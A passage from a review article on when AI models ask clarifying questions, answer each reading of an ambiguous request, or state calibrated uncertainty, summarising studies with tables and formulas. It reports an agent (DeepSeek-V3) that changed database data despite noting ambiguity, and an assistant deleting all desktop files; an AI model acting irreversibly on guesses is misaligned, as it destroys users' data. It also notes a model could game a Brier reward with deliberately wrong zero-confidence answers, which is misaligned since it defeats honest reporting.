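However, users may not read a stated assumption or act on it. In Poelitz and colleagues' block puzzle, people still accepted more than half of the wrong moves after seeing an exact description of the chosen piece. That risk is tolerable when the question is about football salaries, but not when an agent is about to delete a folder, because a later correction won't bring the folder back. An agent should ask and wait for the reply before doing anything irreversible.

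On a long task, an agent can compromise by stating its assumption and starting work while the user reads it. If a report takes 20 minutes to write and the user objects within the first minute, the agent wastes at most one minute of work instead of 20. Users who are happy with the assumption lose almost nothing.

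## Training and instructing models to ask, or to answer each reading

A developer who wants a model to ask at better moments can give it instructions, show it examples or reward it for good questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer*, by Khebour and Krishnaswamy, compares these approaches on one task. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plays a shop assistant. A customer refers to an item, as in "What size is that jacket?", and the model sees the conversation so far and a list of the items the customer could mean, with details such as brand, price and position in the shop. It can name an item or ask up to three questions, each about one attribute. The model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 point for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. A program plays the customer and always replies truthfully.

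The test has 2,483 conversations, of which 1,701 end in a clear request and 782 in an ambiguous one.

| Approach | Asked when the request was clear | Didn't ask when it was ambiguous | Right item | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about asking | 51.9% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 0.486 |
| Instruction to answer immediately | 0% | 100% | 79.2% | 0.584 |
| Instruction to ask once, then answer | 100% | 0% | 89.2% | 0.684 |
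| Instruction to reason about ambiguity first | 78.6% | 16.5% | 85.5% | 0.518 |
| Rule: ask only below 60% confidence | 0% | 40.2% | 84.5% | 0.646 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.938 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0% | 0% | 98.3% | 0.926 |

Without instructions about asking, the untrained model was no more accurate than when it always answered immediately. Its main fault was that it almost never asked for clarification, although the 51.9% makes it seem to ask at the wrong times. Most of the replies behind that figure were not needless requests for clarification. The scoring program counted any reply that ended with a question mark as a question, and many of these replies were sales talk, such as "Is there anything else you need help with?" In a smaller set of conversations, 368 of the model's opening replies counted as questions, but 234 of them were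 offers or follow-ups, and only 6 asked which item the customer meant.

Instructions helped, but none got the model to ask selectively. Asking one clarifying question on every request scored higher than asking only when the model's confidence was low, because that rule missed two fifths of the ambiguous requests.

For the fine-tuning, the researchers wrote a program that had access to the right item and always asked about the attribute that best narrowed the list. The model learned to imitate it from about 30,000 conversations, and then made no mistakes about whether to ask. However, this decision was easy because the list contained only one item when a request was clear, so the model could decide by checking the length of the list. It learned to do this almost perfectly from 150 conversations. An ordinary assistant has to work out the possible readings itself, which models have been found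 to do badly.

Learning to choose good questions and when to stop asking took much more data. On conversations that needed two or more questions, the model was right 33% of the time after training on 150 examples and 88% after training on the full set.

Reinforcement learning added little to this. Two standard methods ended slightly below the fine-tuned model they started from, mostly because they stopped one question too early. The researchers' method, BACE, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and trains a small add-on to choose between the question and the answer that the model proposes. Its average reward was 0.940, against 0.938 for fine-tuning alone. BACE did better on the 48 hardest conversations, but only by 27 successes to 23. Over 99% of its decisions followed one rule, which was to ask while more than one item was left.

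Khebour and Krishnaswamy used only this dataset, so their results don't show whether the gains carry over to other tasks. A new task would also need a way to produce the list of candidates.

### Rewarding the conversation or the question

Training by imitation requires an expert that already knows when to ask. Three methods instead score different questions or conversations that the model tries. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply by how the rest of the conversation turns out. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) scores the question itself. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) has the model hold several conversations about the same task and trains it on the contrast between the best and the worst. The table also includes the fine-tuning from the shopping study and a method that answers every reading of a request.

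| Source | What earns the reward | What data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When to Ask, When to Answer* (fine-tuning) | Doing what the expert program does | All the readings, and which one is right | Treats a needless question and a wrong answer as equally bad |
| Wu and colleagues | A good result, a short conversation and an engaging style | A goal for each task and a simulated user | Depends partly on an AI judge's taste |
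| Acikgoz and colleagues | A question in the right format that an AI judge rates highly | Ambiguous conversations and a judge | Doesn't penalise needless questions |
| Dou and Liu | A conversation that makes the ideal answer more probable | User profiles, with an ideal answer for each | Relies on ideal answers written by a model |
| *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* | Covering every accepted answer, without extras if the request is clear | Questions with all their accepted answers | Can still list extra answers to clear questions |

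CollabLLM extends the double-turn preferences of Zhang, Knox and Choi from one later exchange to several. Training works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a goal that the trained model can't see, such as writing a particular article.
2. The trained model writes several possible replies to the user's message.
3. For each reply, the two models continue the conversation for a few turns, more than once.
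4. A program scores the resulting conversations, and the average becomes the reward for that reply.
5. Training makes the replies with higher rewards more probable.

The score for a conversation is

$$R = S - \min(\lambda \cdot T, 1) + J$$

where $S$ measures success at the task, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\lambda$ sets the cost per token, and $J$ is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. A clarifying question lengthens the conversation, so it usually has to improve the result to be worth asking. But a question can also earn points from the judge simply by making the conversation more interactive.

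Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and tested it on three kinds of task, again with a simulated user. For the trained version in the table, they used DPO on conversations generated during training.

| Version | Articles (similarity to the target) | Code (passed the tests) | Maths (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| With instructions to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
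| Trained | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper's main result is an 18.5% improvement in performance over the version with instructions. This is a relative increase, so a gain of 4 percentage points in maths counts as 32%. Conversations also became shorter, by about 1,000 tokens in maths compared with the untrained model. The instructed version sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

The reported 46.3% gain in interactivity is weaker evidence, because the training reward also included an AI judge's rating of interactivity. Wu and colleagues' study of 201 online workers, who wrote documents with different assistants, is more convincing. Those using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time.

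CollabLLM also provides a cleaner test of whether judging only the next message is a problem. Zhang, Knox and Choi used different kinds of scores for their single-turn and double-turn methods. For the article task, Wu and colleagues applied the same combined score either to the immediate reply or to the simulated conversation after it. Scoring the conversation led to better articles and shorter conversations, which is good evidence for rewarding later turns, at least when a simulated user supplies them.

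SpeakRL trains a model, again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and trains in which the user has left something unclear. The model writes out its reasoning and then a clarifying question. It earns up to 1 point for using the right format, plus a score from an AI judge for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. The reward doesn't depend on what happens after the question, including whether the booking succeeds.

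Bookings still succeeded much more often after training, and conversations became shorter even though the model had learned to ask.

| Model | Successful bookings | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on example conversations | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 6.3 |

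DPO scored less than half a point below SpeakRL, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. The DPO training paired conversations that succeeded after a clarifying question with ones that failed without it. Training on this contrast seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm, since training on good conversations alone helped very little.

SpeakRL's success weakens the argument that a reward has to include later turns. Starling, the general-purpose reward model in the study by Zhang, Knox and Choi, distinguished poorly between useful and useless questions, but SpeakRL's judge had specific criteria for a good clarifying question. However, SpeakRL's format reward encourages the model to ask even when no question is needed. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to repetitive questions in other settings. Their test used the same part of the booking dataset as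 the training conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote those conversations, rated the questions and played the user, so the results may partly reflect what suits that one model.

Dou and Liu train a model to handle requests that depend on personal preferences, such as a pasta recipe for someone who may be vegetarian. Another model sees a profile of the user and writes an ideal answer. The model being trained can't see the profile and holds ten conversations with a simulated user about the same task. The method selects the conversations that make the ideal answer most and least probable, then applies DPO to the pair. An earlier method, STaR-GATE, trained only on the best conversation, so it didn't discourage irrelevant questions. Dou and Liu report a 9.32% improvement on standard tests of eliciting preferences.

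### Answering each reading

Saparina and Lapata trained a model to answer every reading of a request and label each answer, so that the user doesn't have to reply to a question. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, they use one reward for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones:

$$R_{recall} = \frac{m}{|A|} \qquad\qquad R_{precision} = \frac{m}{|P|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of accepted answers, $P$ is the set of answers the model lists, and $m$ is the number of listed answers that match an accepted one, with partial credit where only some of the words match. The reward for ambiguous questions is based on recall, so the model has to cover all the accepted answers. Clear questions have only one accepted answer, and their reward is based on precision, so any extra answer lowers it.

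Suppose the accepted answers to the football question are one soccer player and one NFL player. Naming only the soccer player earns 0.5, and naming both earns 1. Adding an Australian rules player still earns 1, because recall doesn't penalize extra answers. If the user had asked about soccer players, naming the right one would earn 1, and adding the NFL player would reduce the reward to 0.5.

The method needs questions with all their accepted answers, but it doesn't need written-out readings or clarifying questions. Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B separately on questions about a passage of text and on requests to search a database. In one database request, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may or may not apply to the horror films. In the table, the columns for ambiguous questions show how often the model found every accepted answer, and those for clear questions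 show the share of its listed answers that were right.

| Version of Qwen3 4B | Passages, ambiguous | Passages, clear | Databases, ambiguous | Databases, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Trained with the two rewards | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

The rewards worked well for databases. For passages, they improved coverage of ambiguous questions but did not reduce extra answers to clear ones. Precision on the clear questions was 40.6% before training and 40.7% after, so more than half of the answers the model listed were still wrong or unnecessary. The model found the right answer to 90.9% of the clear questions, and Saparina and Lapata conclude from this that it recognises when a question has one intent. But a model that lists several guesses can also have high recall.

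This is partly because the training data had three ambiguous questions for every clear one. When the researchers used the dataset's natural mix, which is mostly clear questions, precision on clear passage questions rose to 82.1%, but the model found every accepted answer to only 15.5% of the ambiguous ones. A developer therefore has to decide how many extra answers to tolerate for better coverage. The right balance depends on how often users' requests are ambiguous.

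Larger models don't get the same coverage from instructions alone. On ambiguous database requests, GPT-5.4 found every accepted answer only 8.4% of the time at low reasoning effort and 16.0% at high effort. It must have missed many of the readings, because at high effort it answered 82% of clear requests correctly. If it had written a separate query for each reading with that accuracy, it would have got both readings of a two-way ambiguity right about two thirds of the time. Some of its errors may also come from not knowing the dataset's conventions, such as which columns to return.

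The ability partly carried over to unfamiliar databases. Without more training, the model found every accepted answer to 49.1% of the requests in a second collection, compared with 9.1% for the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning had done nearly as well as the best method in the shopping study, but that study tested it only on the kind of conversation used in training. The database results suggest that training by imitation can fail badly on unfamiliar material.

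A list is most useful when there are only a few short answers and the user may not know enough to answer a clarifying question. One passage in the study covers the history of Silesia, and the user asks "What other state ruled it?" A user who hasn't read the passage would find it hard to say which century they mean, but could choose from a list that labels the Holy Roman Empire as the ruler in the 14th century.

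In one experiment, the trained model turned its readings into an open question, a larger model wrote the replies users might give, and the trained model answered each reply. This method found every accepted answer for 55.3% of the ambiguous questions about passages and 63.4% of those about databases. Listing an answer for each reading did better, at 61.0% and 74.1%. The experiment was a weak test of clarifying questions, though, because the model had not been trained to write them. The scoring also ignored the time users would spend reading a list or replying to a question.

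Lists work less well when there are many readings. The method allows up to five, but about 7% of AmbigQA questions have more, and one has 41. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may suit such cases better. The labels can also be useless, as when the model's only stated interpretation was that the question was ambiguous and its answer was "Unknown". Most labels were sensible, however, and annotators judged that about 90% fitted the answers given with them.

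Answering each reading also makes responses long, and few people who ask for one report on football salaries want two full ones. A model can instead list the readings and ask the user to choose one, which is often easier than answering an open question.

### Agents with missing details

An agent often can't act on every reading. If two folders fit the description "the old backup folder", deleting both would be worse than guessing. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents on 200 tasks involving databases and operating systems and 150 tasks that use online services through APIs. Language models rewrote the instructions to introduce one of four faults: an unclear goal, a false premise, missing or confusing details, or ambiguous wording. The agents attempted each task with the original instructions, with the faulty ones, and with the faulty ones plus a tool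 for asking a simulated user questions.

These are the average success rates for the instructions with missing or confusing details, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Condition | Databases and operating systems | Online services, all seven models | Online services, without Gemini, Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 84% | 70% | 70% |
| Faulty instructions, no questions | 41% | 55% | 52% |
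| Faulty instructions, questions allowed | 60% | 33% | 52% |

In the database and operating-system tasks, asking recovered a little under half of the loss. Successful attempts took an average of 5.7 rounds when agents could ask, about one more than the 4.8 with the original instructions. Agents succeeded in 57% of the tasks when the simulated user avoided giving details, and in more than 67% when the user was decisive or logical.

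In tests with online services by Bao, Zhang and colleagues, three of the seven models did much worse when they had the option to ask: Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50% to 2%, Llama 4 from 57% to 2% and Qwen3 from 67% to 18%. The average of the other four didn't change, so the results don't support the researchers' claim of a "Clarification Paradox" in which the option to ask makes all the models worse. They found that after switching to conversation, some agents stopped writing commands in the format the services required, while others gave up when they got a technical error. The large drops therefore probably reflect a problem with how these three models handled the extra tool, rather than the effect of good or bad questions.

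Asking can also help when the task is to write code, but the evidence is more limited. In Wu and colleagues' coding task, a simulated user with one of 600 programming problems in mind worked with an 8-billion-parameter model over several turns. Telling the model to ask questions raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 9.3% to 11.0%, and the best trained version reached 14.0%. Most programs still failed, so clarifying the request solved only a small part of the problem for this model. Agents can also find some missing details in existing code, as the Claude models did in *Ambig-SWE*.

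### Rules for when agents should ask

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes rules for such cases. The October 2025 version gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

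The Spec also has a general rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists this as a guideline in the February 2025 version, meaning a default that users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says agents with incomplete instructions should fill in details themselves while keeping side effects under control. An agent could therefore reasonably draft a report on soccer salaries without asking which sport the user meant, but it shouldn't guess which of two folders to delete.

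*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec as a whole. DRIFT-BENCH measures a closely related behaviour, though it wasn't built around the Spec. In its database and operating-system tasks, Bao, Zhang and colleagues recorded whether an agent used a high-risk tool, such as one that changes data, before asking an effective question. Agents avoided doing so in nearly 60% of the tasks with unclear goals, but in about 29% of those with false premises or missing details.

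These averages cover all seven models, only two of which are OpenAI's, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI's models follow its rules. The measure also counts an agent as unsafe even if it guessed correctly, and as safe if it never used a high-risk tool. One of the paper's examples shows the kind of action the desktop rule is meant to prevent. A user asked for a "sensible" value in a database column wherever two rows were "adequately related". DeepSeek-V3 noted the ambiguity, then changed the data anyway, treating rows as related because they had the same number of games played. It had no tool for asking in that test, but it could have left the data unchanged and explained what was missing.

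## Stating calibrated uncertainty

A model that answers without asking for clarification can still tell the user how likely its answer is to be right. This works well for knowledge uncertainty. If someone asks who voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book* and the model replies "Sterling Holloway, but I'm only about 70% sure", the user knows to check the name before relying on it.

The same number is misleading if the user hasn't named the film. Suppose the model has no uncertainty about who voiced the snake in either film (Scarlett Johansson in 2016, Holloway in 1967), and 70% of the people who ask mean the 2016 film. "Scarlett Johansson, 70% sure" is then perfectly calibrated, because 70% of users get the name they wanted. But it wrongly suggests that the model is unsure about the casting. A user who meant the 1967 film might look Johansson up, find that she did voice the snake, and end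 up more confident in the wrong name.

When the readings of a question have different answers, the chance that an answer suits the user is the probability that the user meant that reading times the probability that the answer is right under it. This chance is 70% both when the model is certain of the reading but 70% sure of the answer ($1.0 \times 0.7$) and when it is 70% sure of the reading but certain of the answer ($0.7 \times 1.0$). The model should search only in the first case. In the second, it can answer both readings without giving a percentage. For example, if a user asks who voiced Kaa in *The Jungle Book*, it can say "Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film, Sterling Holloway in the 1967 one." If the model were also unsure about Holloway, it should attach a percentage to his name.

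Researchers often combine the two kinds of uncertainty in one score. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) samples several readings of a question and answers to them, then computes confidence in the final answer regardless of the reading. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) likewise treats lower confidence on ambiguous inputs as a mark of a good estimator. A combined score can help a system decide whether to answer at all, but users can't tell from it what to do next.

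An error predictor based on how much a model's answers vary can mistake ambiguity for error. In an example from *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a question about the number of levels in a game has two valid answers, 256 in total and 21 before the difficulty stops rising. The predictor put the chance of error at 73.8%. However, *MAQA* (2024) found that confidence methods lost less accuracy on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than on questions that ask for several answers.

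### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states one of three levels of confidence with each.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence level. Here it is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.07$. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Real models produce many different confidence values, so researchers usually sort the answers into about ten bands and compare average confidence with accuracy in each.

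This model is overconfident mainly when it expresses the most confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

A second measure, discrimination, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. As in the block puzzle, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average. The model in the table scores only 0.57, although its calibration error is fairly low.

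### Why the honest number scores best

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a penalty. It is proper if a forecaster can expect the lowest penalty by reporting what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

$$(q - a)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated confidence, and $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows the expected results for a model that assigns its answer a 70% chance of being right.

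| Reported confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$ |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.30$ |

If a model's actual belief is $p$ and it reports $q$, its expected penalty is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero only if $q = p$.

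The difference must be squared so that exaggerating confidence doesn't lower the penalty. If the penalty were the distance between $q$ and $a$, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0. The Brier score also requires more of a model than the confidence targets proposed for benchmarks, which only require it to determine whether its confidence is above a threshold.

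### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the Brier score into reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence. The reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. If a model's stated confidence matches its probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p^2$, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

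Rewarding calibration alone would be risky, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer earns 0, and any answer with a chance of being right can earn more. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

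Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table compares RLCR with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA and on six datasets the model hadn't trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
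|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got the same figures as a model that states 100% confidence every time. It is an easy baseline to beat, especially as it wasn't trained to state a confidence. Against the second model, a tougher comparison, RLCR was only slightly better calibrated, but it separated right answers from wrong ones much better on unfamiliar datasets and used one model instead of two.

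RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points. In a separate experiment on maths, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis, calibration improved further, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the right-or-wrong reward. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of what it had learned earlier.

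The reward mattered much more for calibration than the written analysis. Prompting the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, and skipping it cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. The reward also does not depend on why an answer might be wrong. A model could learn to report 20% confidence whenever a paragraph is missing, which would be calibrated, but a user who has the paragraph needs to know that it is missing.

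### Rewarding well-placed abstention

RLCR's reward gives even a wild guess a positive expected value, so the model has no incentive to abstain. A simple alternative is to give "I'm uncertain" a fixed reward between 0, the reward for a wrong answer, and 1, the reward for a right one. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2026) explains why this tends to fail with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. GRPO encourages attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it.

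Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an uncertain reply earns 0.8, and the model makes eight attempts at each problem. On an easy problem, six are right, one is wrong and one is uncertain. The average reward is 0.85, so training discourages the uncertain reply, which earns less than that. On a hard problem, one is right, four are wrong and three are uncertain. The average is 0.425, and the three uncertain replies together get about twice as much encouragement as the right one. The model learns to be overconfident on easy problems and to give up on hard ones.

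UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It then gives each uncertain reply a multiple, $\gamma$, of the encouragement that a right answer gets:

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u + P_w}(1 - P_u) - \frac{P_r}{P_r + P_w}P_u$$

$P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$ are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain attempts. The first term encourages uncertainty when the model makes many errors and rarely expresses uncertainty. The second discourages it when the model is usually right but often abstains. In the easy example, $\gamma$ is about 0.33, so training now encourages the uncertain reply. In the hard example, $\gamma$ is about 0.28, and the three uncertain replies together get slightly less encouragement than the single right answer.

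Zeng and colleagues tested this on two models with about 8 billion parameters. The percentages below are calculated from their precision and F1 scores. "General" means multiple-choice questions on science and other subjects.

| Model and task | Right-or-wrong reward: right / wrong / uncertain | UCPO: right / wrong / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, maths | 74 / 24 / 2 | 73 / 19 / 9 |
| Qwen3, general | 73 / 26 / 1 | 64 / 15 / 21 |
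| Llama 3.1, maths | 20 / 80 / 0 | 19 / 42 / 39 |
| Llama 3.1, general | 49 / 51 / 0 | 36 / 17 / 47 |

In maths, UCPO removed nearly half of Llama's wrong answers while losing only about one right answer per 100 questions. Fixed rewards did much worse. With a fixed reward of 0.5 or more, Llama eventually marked its answers as uncertain on practically every training problem.

Abstaining lost more right answers on the general questions. Zeng and colleagues point out that some of these were lucky guesses, since a multiple-choice format rewards guessing. The figures for Llama support this. It abstained on 47 of every 100 questions, and answering them would have added about 14 right answers. That is 29%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing with four options. The equivalent figure for Qwen is about 44%, so some of its abstentions withheld right answers that were not lucky guesses. These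 estimates are rough because they compare separately trained models.

UCPO also discards any problem that the model gets wrong on every attempt, and those problems are often the furthest beyond its knowledge boundary. Unlike the labels in UA-Bench, UCPO's single "uncertain" category doesn't distinguish flawed questions from valid ones that the model can't answer.

### When models can choose "I don't know"

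Without such training, models rarely admit uncertainty even when given the option. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions from two medical exam datasets and on real cases from the journals of the American Medical Association (JAMA). It replaced the right answer with an option that let the model avoid choosing a wrong one. With three wrong options left on the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Otherwise, it chose a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

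Guo and colleagues then offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together, and told the models to choose the second if they weren't sure. On average, the models chose "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the dataset, and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in under 1% of cases and GPT-4o in under 3%, so the strongest models were among those that chose it least often.

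The researchers also report that a model's "humility deficit", its accuracy when the right answer is present minus its abstention rate when that answer is absent, generally grows with model size. The deficit is a poor measure of reluctance to abstain, because it can grow even as abstention improves if accuracy improves faster. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" on about 50% of the JAMA cases, compared with about 30% for GPT-4o.

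Adding an "I don't know" option should have drawn some choices away from the wrong answers, but only four of the 17 models shifted as expected on the JAMA cases. The others rarely chose the new option, yet its presence moved their choices between "None of the above" and the wrong answers, in either direction. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, the option raised its share of wrong answers by 3% on the JAMA cases and lowered it by 2% on MedQA, one of the exam datasets. With step-by-step reasoning, the option lowered that share by 6% on the JAMA cases and raised it by 7% on MedQA. The paper's claim that the option increases wrong answers is therefore too broad. Exam questions also nearly always have a right answer among the options, so the format may lead models to pick one.

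### How people respond

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time, and everyone could search the web. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". These hedges appeared at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

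| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges made people significantly more accurate, but the effect of the impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. People still did no better with the hedged AI than without any AI.

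Random hedges seem to have helped by making people warier of the whole system. The first-person group was right on 73.6% of the questions where the AI did not hedge, compared with 63.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. Extra caution helps when a system is wrong half the time, but random hedges on a system that is nearly always right would probably waste people's time or put them off good answers. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale). Together with raters' dislike of uncertainty, this gives developers a commercial reason to leave hedges out.

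In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) matched the hedges to the model's own confidence. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information in the probabilities did not reach them.

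People also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of that error may differ in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the explanations said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This filtering only simulates an assistant whose wording matches its confidence, but people clearly took the wording into account.

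Matched wording still didn't make people's own answers more accurate. The participants had no outside source and mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. But in the study by Kim and colleagues, people could look things up, and 93% of those without the AI reported doing so. A hedge is a warning to be careful, which improves people's answers only if they have something more reliable than the model to go on.

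### What verbal uncertainty lacks

Words express probabilities imprecisely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also take the word to mean a higher probability when the stakes are higher, as when the risk is deafness rather than insomnia. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes large differences in what people consider "very confident".

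Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should communicate uncertainty more like people do, and one thing they find missing is consistency. An individual speaker tends to use "probably" for much the same probability each time, so listeners can learn what it means. To see whether models do this, the researchers asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator. The way the models expressed uncertainty varied widely between roles, and so did their calibration. If "fairly sure" means 80% in one conversation and 55% in the next, users can't learn how much to rely on it.

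They also want models to adapt to the user, since people differ in how much risk they accept and how much they already know, but this is harder to reconcile with consistency. A model could safely vary how much it explains, but if it varied the meaning of "probably" from user to user, two people comparing answers would misunderstand each other.

The third gap is whether to express uncertainty in words or numbers. Speakers tend to prefer using words, while listeners tend to prefer numbers, though "73%" can imply a precision the model doesn't have. Ulmer and colleagues favour fluent wording where precision matters less. Numbers seem better for a drug dose or a legal deadline, provided someone has checked the model's calibration on that kind of question.

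### When a hedge carries no information

One objection is that a model could be calibrated but uninformative if it added its average accuracy to every answer. Users would probably soon skip the phrase, as people skip standard disclaimers.

Calibration has to come with discrimination, and the Brier score rewards both. Suppose half of the model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. Reporting the overall 60% every time gives an average penalty of 0.24. Reporting 90% and 30% where they apply gives $0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5 \times 0.21 = 0.15$. Both policies are perfectly calibrated, but the second also shows the user which answers to check.

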